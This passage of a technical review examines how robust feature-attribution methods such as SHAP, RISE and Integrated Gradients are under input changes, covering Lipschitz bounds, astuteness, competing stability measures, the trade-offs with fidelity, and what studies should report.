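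RISE has the lowest proven bound but the highest constant for the sum, so choosing a method by its proven bound would be a mistake here. Each RISE score includes the contributions of the other features, so increasing one feature raises every score.

For the Banzhaf value, other results in the paper give a much tighter bound. Lin and colleagues calculate a second factor, the spectral norm, which limits how much a method can magnify the combined change in the model's outputs on all 2ᵈ subsets. For the Banzhaf value it is 2/√(2ᵈ). The combined change is at most √(2ᵈ) · L · ‖x − y‖, so the scores change by at most 2L · ‖x − y‖, whatever the number of features. With 100 features and L = 1, this lowers the bound on the constant from 20 to 2. However, robustness alone is a poor reason to prefer the Banzhaf value, because its scores need not add up to the difference between the prediction and the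 baseline output. In the smallest-feature example, they are nearly zero even when the prediction is large.

Some versions of SHAP replace the removed features with values that are likely given the remaining ones. If age and income are correlated, for example, changing the applicant's age also changes which incomes the method tries. This adds a second source of instability, and L in the bound becomes

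L + 2BM.

Here B is the largest absolute output of the model, and M limits how quickly the distribution of the removed features can change with the remaining ones. If the model outputs probabilities, the added term is twice as large as it needs to be, because two averages of numbers between 0 and 1 can differ by at most 1, not 2.

Lin and colleagues tested the bounds on a logistic regression with four Gaussian features, two of them correlated. The coefficients that generated the labels were 5, 0, 3 and 1. The slope of the logistic function is at most ¼, so a model with these coefficients has L = √35/4, or about 1.48. Putting this L into their formula for SHAP gives the following values.

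| Correlation | M | Bound with likely replacement values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 10.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.54 | 18.2 |
| 0.99 | 4.99 | 45.8 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |

With a fixed baseline, the bound is 5.9 at every correlation. The researchers altered 50 test inputs in 50 random directions at each of 50 sizes. The largest attribution distances stayed below the bounds and grew in proportion to L when the researchers scaled the coefficients. Likely replacement values produced larger changes than the other two options, as the theory suggests. But even with a correlation of 1, where the bound is infinite, the observed changes were limited. Lin and colleagues call their bounds conservative, though some of the gap may also come from using random alterations, which can miss the worst case.

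### Finding the model's own constant

Applying these bounds to a neural network requires a bound on L. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. In a network of linear layers and ReLU units, L is at most the product of the layers' spectral norms. Transformers are harder to bound because standard attention multiplies parts of the input by each other and has no global Lipschitz constant unless the size of the inputs is limited.

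The product of the layers' spectral norms can be far too high because it ignores cancellation between layers. Suppose the first layer feeds x into two ReLU units and the second subtracts one unit's output from the other's. The network always returns 0, so L is 0. But each layer has a spectral norm of √2, so the product is 2. In deep networks such errors multiply, and the factor 2√d then multiplies the result.

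Lin and colleagues tried to lower L with weight decay, which penalises large weights during training. They trained networks on white wine ratings, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ten ImageNet classes. Stronger weight decay made SHAP scores change less under random alterations. They found similar results on the wine and MNIST data with Pearson and rank correlations, which don't depend on the overall scale of the scores, so smaller scores alone don't explain the effect. Accuracy changed little on the first three datasets, but strong weight decay could reduce it on the ImageNet classes.

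Weight decay controls the spectral norm only indirectly. It penalises the sum of a layer's squared weights, whose square root is called the Frobenius norm. The stable rank connects the two:

stable rank = (Frobenius norm)²/(spectral norm)².

A layer's stable rank is 1 if the layer responds to only one direction in its input, and higher if it responds to many directions with similar strength. A layer that passes 100 numbers on unchanged has a spectral norm of 1, a Frobenius norm of 10 and a stable rank of 100. A layer with the same Frobenius norm but a stable rank of 1 has a spectral norm of 10. For a given Frobenius norm, a higher stable rank therefore gives a smaller upper bound on L.

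The stable rank alone does not measure robustness, because multiplying all of a layer's weights by 10 leaves it unchanged but makes the layer lengthen vectors ten times as much. Comparing two models by their stable ranks makes sense only if their weights are of similar size. Even then, the comparison is about L, which does not bound the constant of a plain gradient.

### Astuteness

Instead of bounding the ratio for every pair, *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* asks how many pairs satisfy the Lipschitz inequality. Suppose we draw two inputs x and x′ at random from the data and keep the pair only if they are at most r apart. The astuteness of an attribution method φ is

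A(r, λ) = P(‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ λ · ‖x − x′‖, given that ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r).

If 95% of these pairs have a Lipschitz ratio of at most 3, the astuteness at λ = 3 is 0.95. Plotting astuteness against λ shows the distribution of ratios, including the median and other percentiles. A few pairs on opposite sides of a jump hardly affect the curve. For the same reason, astuteness is a poor test of robustness to attackers, whose altered inputs are not random draws from the data.

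The paper connects astuteness to a similar property of the model. A model is probabilistically Lipschitz with constant L if |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for at least a share 1 − α of the nearby pairs. According to the theorems, the attribution then has an astuteness of at least 1 − β at

λ = C · L · √d.

C is 2 for SHAP and for methods that remove one feature at a time, and 1 for RISE. For methods that remove one feature, β equals α. For SHAP, β can be larger, but it should approach α if real inputs rarely contain exact zeros. The theorem for RISE covers only models that satisfy the inequality for every nearby pair. For example, if a model with 16 features satisfies the inequality with L = 0.5 for 90% of nearby pairs, its occlusion scores should have an astuteness of at least 0.9 at λ = 4.

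The probabilistic theorems have a gap, because these methods also run the model on inputs with features set to 0, and the condition on real data doesn't constrain the model's behaviour on those inputs. The proof for removing one feature assumes without justification that the prediction changes at least as much between the complete inputs as between the inputs with a feature removed.

For example, let f(x₁, x₂) = 10 · x₁ · max(0, 1 − x₂), and suppose both features always lie between 1 and 2 in real data. The model returns 0 for every real input, so it satisfies the condition with α = 0 and L as small as we like. But removing x₂ gives an output of 10x₁, so the occlusion score of x₂ is −10x₁. Two inputs that differ only in x₁ therefore have a Lipschitz ratio of 10, although the theorem gives a constant close to 0. The theorem also fails for SHAP, whose scores are 5x₁ and −5x₁, so the ratio is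 √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1. The theorem is sound if the model satisfies the inequality for all nearby pairs, including those with removed features, and its constant is then the same as in the bound of Lin and colleagues.

The paper also compared predicted and observed astuteness for seven datasets, four kinds of classifier and three attribution methods. The third method, CXPlain, scores a feature by the effect of removing it alone. For each classifier, the researchers estimated how often it satisfied the inequality at different values of L and converted the results into a predicted curve. The table gives the areas under some of these curves, on a scale from 0 to 1. Switch and Orange Skin are artificial datasets with ten features.

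| Dataset and classifier | Predicted minimum | SHAP | RISE | CXPlain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, two-layer network | 0.945 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-10, two-layer network | 0.661 | 0.994 | 0.898 | 0.998 |
| Orange Skin, support vector machine | 0.184 | 0.945 | 0.813 | 0.917 |

The observed area was above the predicted minimum in every combination, so the gap in the proof did not cause a visible failure on these models. The prediction for CXPlain was almost exact on Switch, but on Orange Skin it was so low that it provided very little information.

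The test was lenient. Because of the factor 2√d, an L of only 0.1 corresponds to λ = 5.6 for an MNIST image, which allows the attribution to change by up to 5.6 for each unit of input distance. The researchers also set r to the median distance between training examples, so about half of all pairs counted as nearby. Two MNIST images at the median distance often show different digits, and we wouldn't expect them to have the same explanation.

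Another experiment limited the Lipschitz constant of each layer during training. The stricter the limit, the smaller the λ at which astuteness reached 1. The strictest limit reduced test accuracy from 97.6% to 80.9% on MNIST and from 49.7% to 32.8% on CIFAR-10. A milder limit reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point on either dataset. Some of the gain in astuteness may reflect smaller scores, since removing features also tends to make less difference to a model whose output changes less.

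## How to compare methods and report the result

A local Lipschitz constant lets a researcher compare attribution methods, but it doesn't show whether any of them is good enough to use, because a very stable explanation can still be wrong. The comparison holds only for attributions measured in the same way, and another measure may reverse it.

### No value is ideal

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola treated the ratio as purely relative in 2018, and *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* likewise gives no ideal value. A ratio of 1, where the explanation changes exactly as much as the input, is a poor target because the two changes have different units. For the model f(x) = 3x, the score "gradient times input" is 3x, which has a ratio of 3. If we record x in units a tenth the size, every input value becomes ten times larger, the scores stay the same and the ratio drops to 0.3.

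Measuring changes as percentages removes the units, but there is still no single ratio that every method should have. In the same model, a 1% change in x changes "gradient times input" by 1%, so the ratio is 1. The plain gradient is always 3, so its ratio is 0, yet both are correct explanations of the model.

For a few simple models, we can calculate the correct Lipschitz constant. The white-box study used logistic regression, where the log odds of the prediction are a weighted sum of the features, so the correct score of a feature is its weight times its value. One small model in the study has two features, each with a weight of 0.422. Any change in the input changes the correct scores by 0.422 times as much, so the correct Lipschitz constant is 0.422. A method with a lower constant on this model must be wrong for some inputs.

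### Rankings under different measures

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, compared six attribution methods on six image classifiers. Their own method, ERIG, moves from a black image to the actual one in 200 steps, like Integrated Gradients (IG). At each step it divides the change in the model's output among the pixels, using the weights

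wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ),

where gᵢ is the gradient for pixel i. A low temperature τ gives most of the weight to the few pixels with the steepest gradients, and a high one spreads it evenly. The main experiments used τ = 3.

Three of the other methods are variants of IG. IDGI weights pixels by their squared gradients, Guided IG steers its path away from steep gradients, and Blur IG uses blurred copies of the image as its path. For each of 100 ImageNet photographs, the researchers tried 50 random changes of up to 0.1 per colour value. The table gives the results for the ResNet101 network and the range of ranks over all six networks, where 1 is the most robust.

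| Method | Max-sensitivity | Local Lipschitz constant | Relative input stability | Rank by either of the first two | Rank by the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERIG | 0.000086 | 0.0000038 | 1.07 | 1 | 1 |
| IDGI | 0.0100 | 0.0004 | 18.7 | 2 | 3–4 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.139 | 0.0062 | 102 | 3–4 | 3–6 |
| Blur IG | 0.175 | 0.0078 | 12.5 | 3–4 | 2 |
| Guided IG | 0.372 | 0.0166 | 88.4 | 5 | 5–6 |
| IG | 0.687 | 0.0307 | 30.3 | 6 | 4–6 |

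Max-sensitivity and the local Lipschitz constant rank the methods identically on every network. The experiment made this almost inevitable because random alterations of an image are nearly all the same size, so the identical rankings are weak evidence that dividing by the input distance makes no difference. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and the L2 length of the alterations here is about 0.1 × √(150,528/3) = 22.4. Each ratio is therefore the attribution distance divided by about 22.4, and the two columns differ by that factor, apart from rounding. On the other networks the factor is between about 26 and 45, presumably because their input images are larger.

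Myana and colleagues also attacked ERIG, IDGI and IG by gradient ascent. The lengths of these alterations varied more, but the two measures still ranked the methods in the same order because the gaps between the methods were so wide. IG's attribution distance was at least 35 times IDGI's on every network, so dividing by the length of the alteration could reverse their order only if the alterations for IG were also at least 35 times longer than those for IDGI.

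Relative input stability gives different rankings because it also takes the length of the original attribution into account. In this paper's version,

relative input stability = Lipschitz ratio × ‖x‖/‖φ(x)‖, at its largest over the altered inputs.

Agarwal and colleagues, who introduced the measure, divide feature by feature, so values published under the same name may not be comparable. For a given photograph, ‖x‖ is the same for every method. Blur IG now comes second on all six networks. ERIG stays first, but its lead over the next-best method shrinks from 31–200 times by max-sensitivity to 1.4–13 times.

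Much of ERIG's advantage on the first two measures comes from its scores being small. A total score of 1 on a single colour value has an L2 length of 1, but the same total spread evenly over 150,528 values has a length of 0.0026. Distances between such short attributions are also small, however much the pattern changes. The printed values imply that IG's attributions on ResNet101 are about 280 times as long as ERIG's. IG's max-sensitivity is about 8,000 times ERIG's, which leaves a factor of about 28 after adjusting for length.

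The same method can rank as the most robust by one measure and the least robust by another. On the Oxford-IIIT Pet dataset with the ViT-B network, ERIG is the most robust of the six methods by max-sensitivity and by the local Lipschitz constant. It is the least robust by relative input stability, at 26.0 compared with 9.9 for Blur IG.

Relative input stability has its own weakness, which is that adding the same large amount to every score makes an explanation look more stable. Suppose an alteration changes two scores from (0.5, 0.3) to (0.3, 0.5). The length of this change is 49% of the length of the original score vector. If we add 10 to every score, it is only 1.9%, although a heat map scaled from the lowest score to the highest looks exactly the same. This may make ERIG look more stable than it is. At τ = 3, a pixel with a gradient of 0.1 gets only 0.3% more weight than one with a gradient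 of 0, so where gradients are small, most of each score is common to all pixels. Myana and colleagues report that the weights do concentrate where the model's output changes fastest, so the size of the effect is unclear. Reporting the Pearson correlation between the old and new maps would help, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it.

### Robust but less accurate

The 2021 white-box study could compare robustness with accuracy because the correct scores were known. It used 20 tabular datasets and three methods: LIME, SHAP and local permutation importance (LPI). LPI replaces a feature's value with values from other records and averages the change in the prediction. These are the averages for logistic regression.

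| Method | Local Lipschitz constant | Rank correlation with the correct scores | Cosine similarity to the correct scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 2.17 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| SHAP | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| LPI | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

LIME was by far the least robust method, yet its scores were the closest to the correct ones by both cosine and Euclidean similarity. SHAP was the most robust method and the least accurate on all three measures. The same held for naive Bayes, the other type of model in the study.

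The robustness figures are weak evidence, however. They rest on only three noisy neighbours per input, and the noise is large, at about one standard deviation in every feature. The printed formula also has the model's output where the attribution should be. Taken literally, it would give all three methods nearly the same value, so the software presumably used the attributions.

The accuracy ranking can also change with how the features are scaled. When the researchers rescaled the features to run from 0 to 1 instead of standardising them, LIME's rank correlation for logistic regression fell from 0.50 to 0.15 and LPI's fell from 0.55 to 0.17. SHAP's stayed at 0.40 and became the highest.

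LPI did better on two other robustness measures in the study. One replaces the five most important features with neutral values, the other replaces all the remaining features, and both measure how much the prediction changes. Neither compares two attributions, so they are closer to tests of fidelity, and it is unsurprising that they disagree with the Lipschitz constant.

### Testing the measures themselves

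If measures disagree, a researcher needs a way to test them. In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) propose that a measure's results should hardly change after a negligible change to the input or the model, and should change clearly after a disruptive one.

The same idea works with changes to the attribution. Multiplying all scores by 10 leaves a heat map unchanged but makes an L2-based Lipschitz constant ten times as large. Adding the same amount to every score does not change the Lipschitz constant but lowers relative input stability. A researcher can run both checks in minutes before starting a search.

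Another useful check is to include a worthless method. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, did this with a method that returns random scores. They ran each method 50 times on the same unaltered input and asked how far down the ranking of features one can trust the order. Two features count as separable if the distributions of their scores overlap little enough. For bell curves of equal width σ whose centres are Δ apart, the separation is

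d = (2Φ(z) − 1)/Φ(z), with z = Δ/(2σ),

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. The separation is 0.55 when the centres are one standard deviation apart and 0.81 when they are two apart. A method's k-stability is the largest k for which the top k features are all separable from each other by at least a chosen threshold.

With a random forest as the model, SHAP had a higher k-stability than LIME on all 50 inputs from each of two datasets. On heart-disease records, SHAP's was higher on 64% of the inputs, LIME's was higher on 26%, and the two tied on 10%. No method had a lower k-stability than the random method on any input. Although k-stability doesn't involve altered inputs, it gives a baseline for how much a ranking varies by chance.

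Myana and colleagues looked for a substitute that needs less computation than the stability measures, because 50 alterations of each of 100 images, at 200 steps each, already require a million passes through the network. They estimated how noisy a single map is, ranked methods and networks by that estimate, and compared the ranking with those from the stability measures. The rank correlation was 0.91 to 0.93 for max-sensitivity and the local Lipschitz constant, but only 0.52 to 0.55 for relative input stability, where it fell to about 0.2 when they left out ERIG. Like max-sensitivity and the local Lipschitz constant, the noise estimate depends on the scale of the scores, which probably explains part of its closer agreement with them.

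### Why a low constant is not enough

An explanation that never changes gets a perfect score for robustness, so Yeh and colleagues also measure infidelity. It tests how well the attribution predicts the effect of a substantial change I to the input:

INFD(φ, x) = E[(I · φ(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²].

The first term is the drop in output that the attribution predicts, and the bracket after it contains the actual drop. For f(x) = 3x and I = 1, the gradient and an explanation that is always 0 are both perfectly stable, but their infidelities are 0 and 9, respectively.

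They also show that if the attribution is much more sensitive than the model, infidelity must be large somewhere near the input. A very high Lipschitz constant therefore suggests that the explanation may be unfaithful, but a low constant doesn't show that it is faithful.

Their main claim is that moderate smoothing lowers both sensitivity and infidelity. On MNIST, smoothing made plain gradients steadier and lowered their infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. It also lowered the infidelity of Integrated Gradients from 2.75 to 1.52. The benefit was smaller on photographs. For gradients multiplied by the input, infidelity fell from 15.99 to 13.94 on CIFAR-10, where max-sensitivity didn't improve, and from 0.25 to 0.24 on ImageNet.

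A theorem gives the conditions. It compares two things with the attribution's squared prediction error, averaged over the neighbouring inputs. C₁ is the variation in the model's own response to the change I between the input and its neighbours, and C₂ is the part of the error that is left after averaging the attributions. Both are shares of that squared error, and then

infidelity after smoothing ≤ C₂/(1 − 2√C₁) · average infidelity of the neighbours before smoothing.

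Smoothing helps if the model responds more steadily than the attribution does and if the attribution's errors at neighbouring inputs cancel. The theorem allows C₁ up to 0.71, but its bound is meaningful only when C₁ is below 0.25, because the denominator must be positive. The triangle inequality gives a better bound, with denominator (1 − √C₁)², that holds for every C₁ below 1. For example, if C₁ is 0.04, smoothing brings infidelity below the average at neighbouring inputs whenever C₂ is less than 0.64.

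Tan and Tian (2023) prove in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness* that SmoothGrad can become less faithful as it becomes more robust. This need not contradict Yeh and colleagues, because the result depends on which input changes the fidelity test uses. For example, the ReLU unit max(0, x) has a gradient of 1 at x = 0.01, while SmoothGrad with σ = 0.2 gives 0.52.

| Changes in the fidelity test | Infidelity of the gradient | Infidelity of SmoothGrad |
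|---|---|---|
| +1 or −1 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| +0.005 or −0.005 | 0 | 0.000006 |

For large changes, SmoothGrad predicts the effect better because it averages gradients from both sides of the kink. For tiny changes, the plain gradient predicts the effect exactly, while SmoothGrad predicts only about half of it. Smoothing therefore reduces fidelity when a researcher studies how the model reacts close to the input, but it may improve fidelity when the researcher removes whole features.

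The most faithful explanation can also be the least stable. Yeh and colleagues constructed an explanation that minimises infidelity when square patches are removed from the image. On ImageNet it had by far the lowest infidelity (0.04) and the highest max-sensitivity (1.33) in the comparison. The low infidelity is expected, since the test used the same kind of change that the method was optimised for, but this doesn't explain the high sensitivity.

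Lower infidelity doesn't always help readers either. In a small experiment, 16 people used explanations to judge whether a model relied on the animal or the caption in pictures that combined the two. Smoothing the gradient lowered its infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38, but their accuracy only rose from 47% to 50%, the level of guessing. With an explanation built to minimise infidelity in this setting, they answered correctly 88% of the time.

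Results for smoothing also depend on the robustness measure. When Myana and colleagues combined Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad, max-sensitivity fell on all six networks. Relative input stability improved on three and worsened on the other three, rising from 30 to 141 on ResNet101. They used only ten noisy copies per image, so random variation between runs may have contributed.

Optimising for stability alone can produce an explanation that gives every pixel almost the same score. In ERIG, this happens as the temperature τ rises and the weights approach equality. The noise measure kept improving as τ rose, while stability improved up to about τ = 3 and then levelled off. Fidelity and overlap with the pictured object were best at intermediate temperatures. At τ = 3, ERIG's fidelity was about the same as that of the best competing methods, so its stability had no obvious drawback. But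 these fidelity tests use only the order of the pixels, so they don't distinguish large differences between scores from negligible ones.

### When a useful explanation has to jump

Some explanations are supposed to provide recourse, which means telling people what to change to get a better outcome. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that no attribution method can provide recourse for every model and also be continuous.

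For example, suppose a model uses only one feature, the hours a person works each week. It approves a benefit for people who work at most 10 or at least 30 hours, and nobody can change their hours by more than 12. The score is positive if working more would help and negative if working less would help.

- Someone who works 15 hours can get down to 10 but can't reach 30, so the score must be negative.
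- Someone who works 25 hours can reach 30 but can't get down to 10, so the score must be positive.
- Everyone in between can reach at least one of the two limits, so everyone needs a score that isn't zero.

A continuous score that is negative at 15 hours and positive at 25 must be zero somewhere in between. A person at that point would get no advice, although they could achieve a better outcome. Advising everyone requires a score that jumps from negative to positive, for example at 20 hours. Two people just on either side of the jump then get opposite advice, and the Lipschitz ratio between them has no upper limit.

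Robustness can still be useful despite the theorem, which concerns models in which different people need to move in different directions. If the model approved everyone above 30 hours, the score could be positive throughout. Fokkema and colleagues also suggest giving people a set of attributions. At 20 hours, the explanation could then show that working either less or more would help.

The result also affects the measures differently. Recourse depends only on the direction of the advice, so scores of −0.001 on one side of the jump and +0.001 on the other would be enough. Max-sensitivity around the jump could then be as low as 0.002, while the local Lipschitz constant grows without limit and the cosine similarity is −1. A better attribution method could not remove the high ratio at such a point without leaving someone with no advice.

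### What to report

Sarpong and Commey argue that an attribution means little without the assumptions behind it, such as the baseline or the path, and propose a checklist for studies that use attributions. A robustness value also means little without its assumptions, so the table lists what a reader needs to interpret one, with examples from published experiments.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
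| Attribution method and settings | ERIG with τ = 3, 200 steps and a black baseline |
| Attribution distance and any scaling of the scores | L2 distance between unscaled scores |
| Input distance | L2 distance between the colour values |
| Neighbourhood and radius | Changes of up to 0.1 in each colour value |
| Whether the predicted class must stay the same | Required in the attacks by Myana and colleagues |
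| Search and budget | 50 random alterations, or attacks from 3 starting points with 100 steps each |
| Control for randomness | 50 reruns on each unaltered input, as in the study by Conti and colleagues |
| Spread over the inputs | Median and quartiles for 100 photographs |
| Worst pairs in full | Both inputs, predictions and attributions, with both distances |
| Fidelity | Infidelity when square patches disappear, as measured by Yeh and colleagues |

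A study that uses several searches should report the highest ratio any of them finds. The attacks on ERIG usually found larger changes than random sampling did. On EfficientNet, they raised its max-sensitivity from 0.000067 to 0.0009, a factor of 13, while IG's rose by a factor of less than 4. But the attacks found slightly lower relative input stability for ERIG than random sampling did on ResNet101 (1.03 against 1.07) and ViT-Base (4.35 against 4.95). The attacks maximised the angle between the attributions, not this ratio, and had to keep the predicted class unchanged.

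When two methods have similar results, counting how often each has the lower ratio on the same inputs is better than comparing their averages. Conti and colleagues compare k-stability this way. Ties need a separate count because otherwise both methods can appear to win on most inputs.

The fidelity score and the Lipschitz constant should be measured on the same model and inputs, and the report should describe how the inputs were changed to measure fidelity. It should also give both numbers for a baseline that returns the same explanation for every input. If the baseline's fidelity is almost as high as that of the method under test, the fidelity test is too weak to show that the method's stability is worth having.
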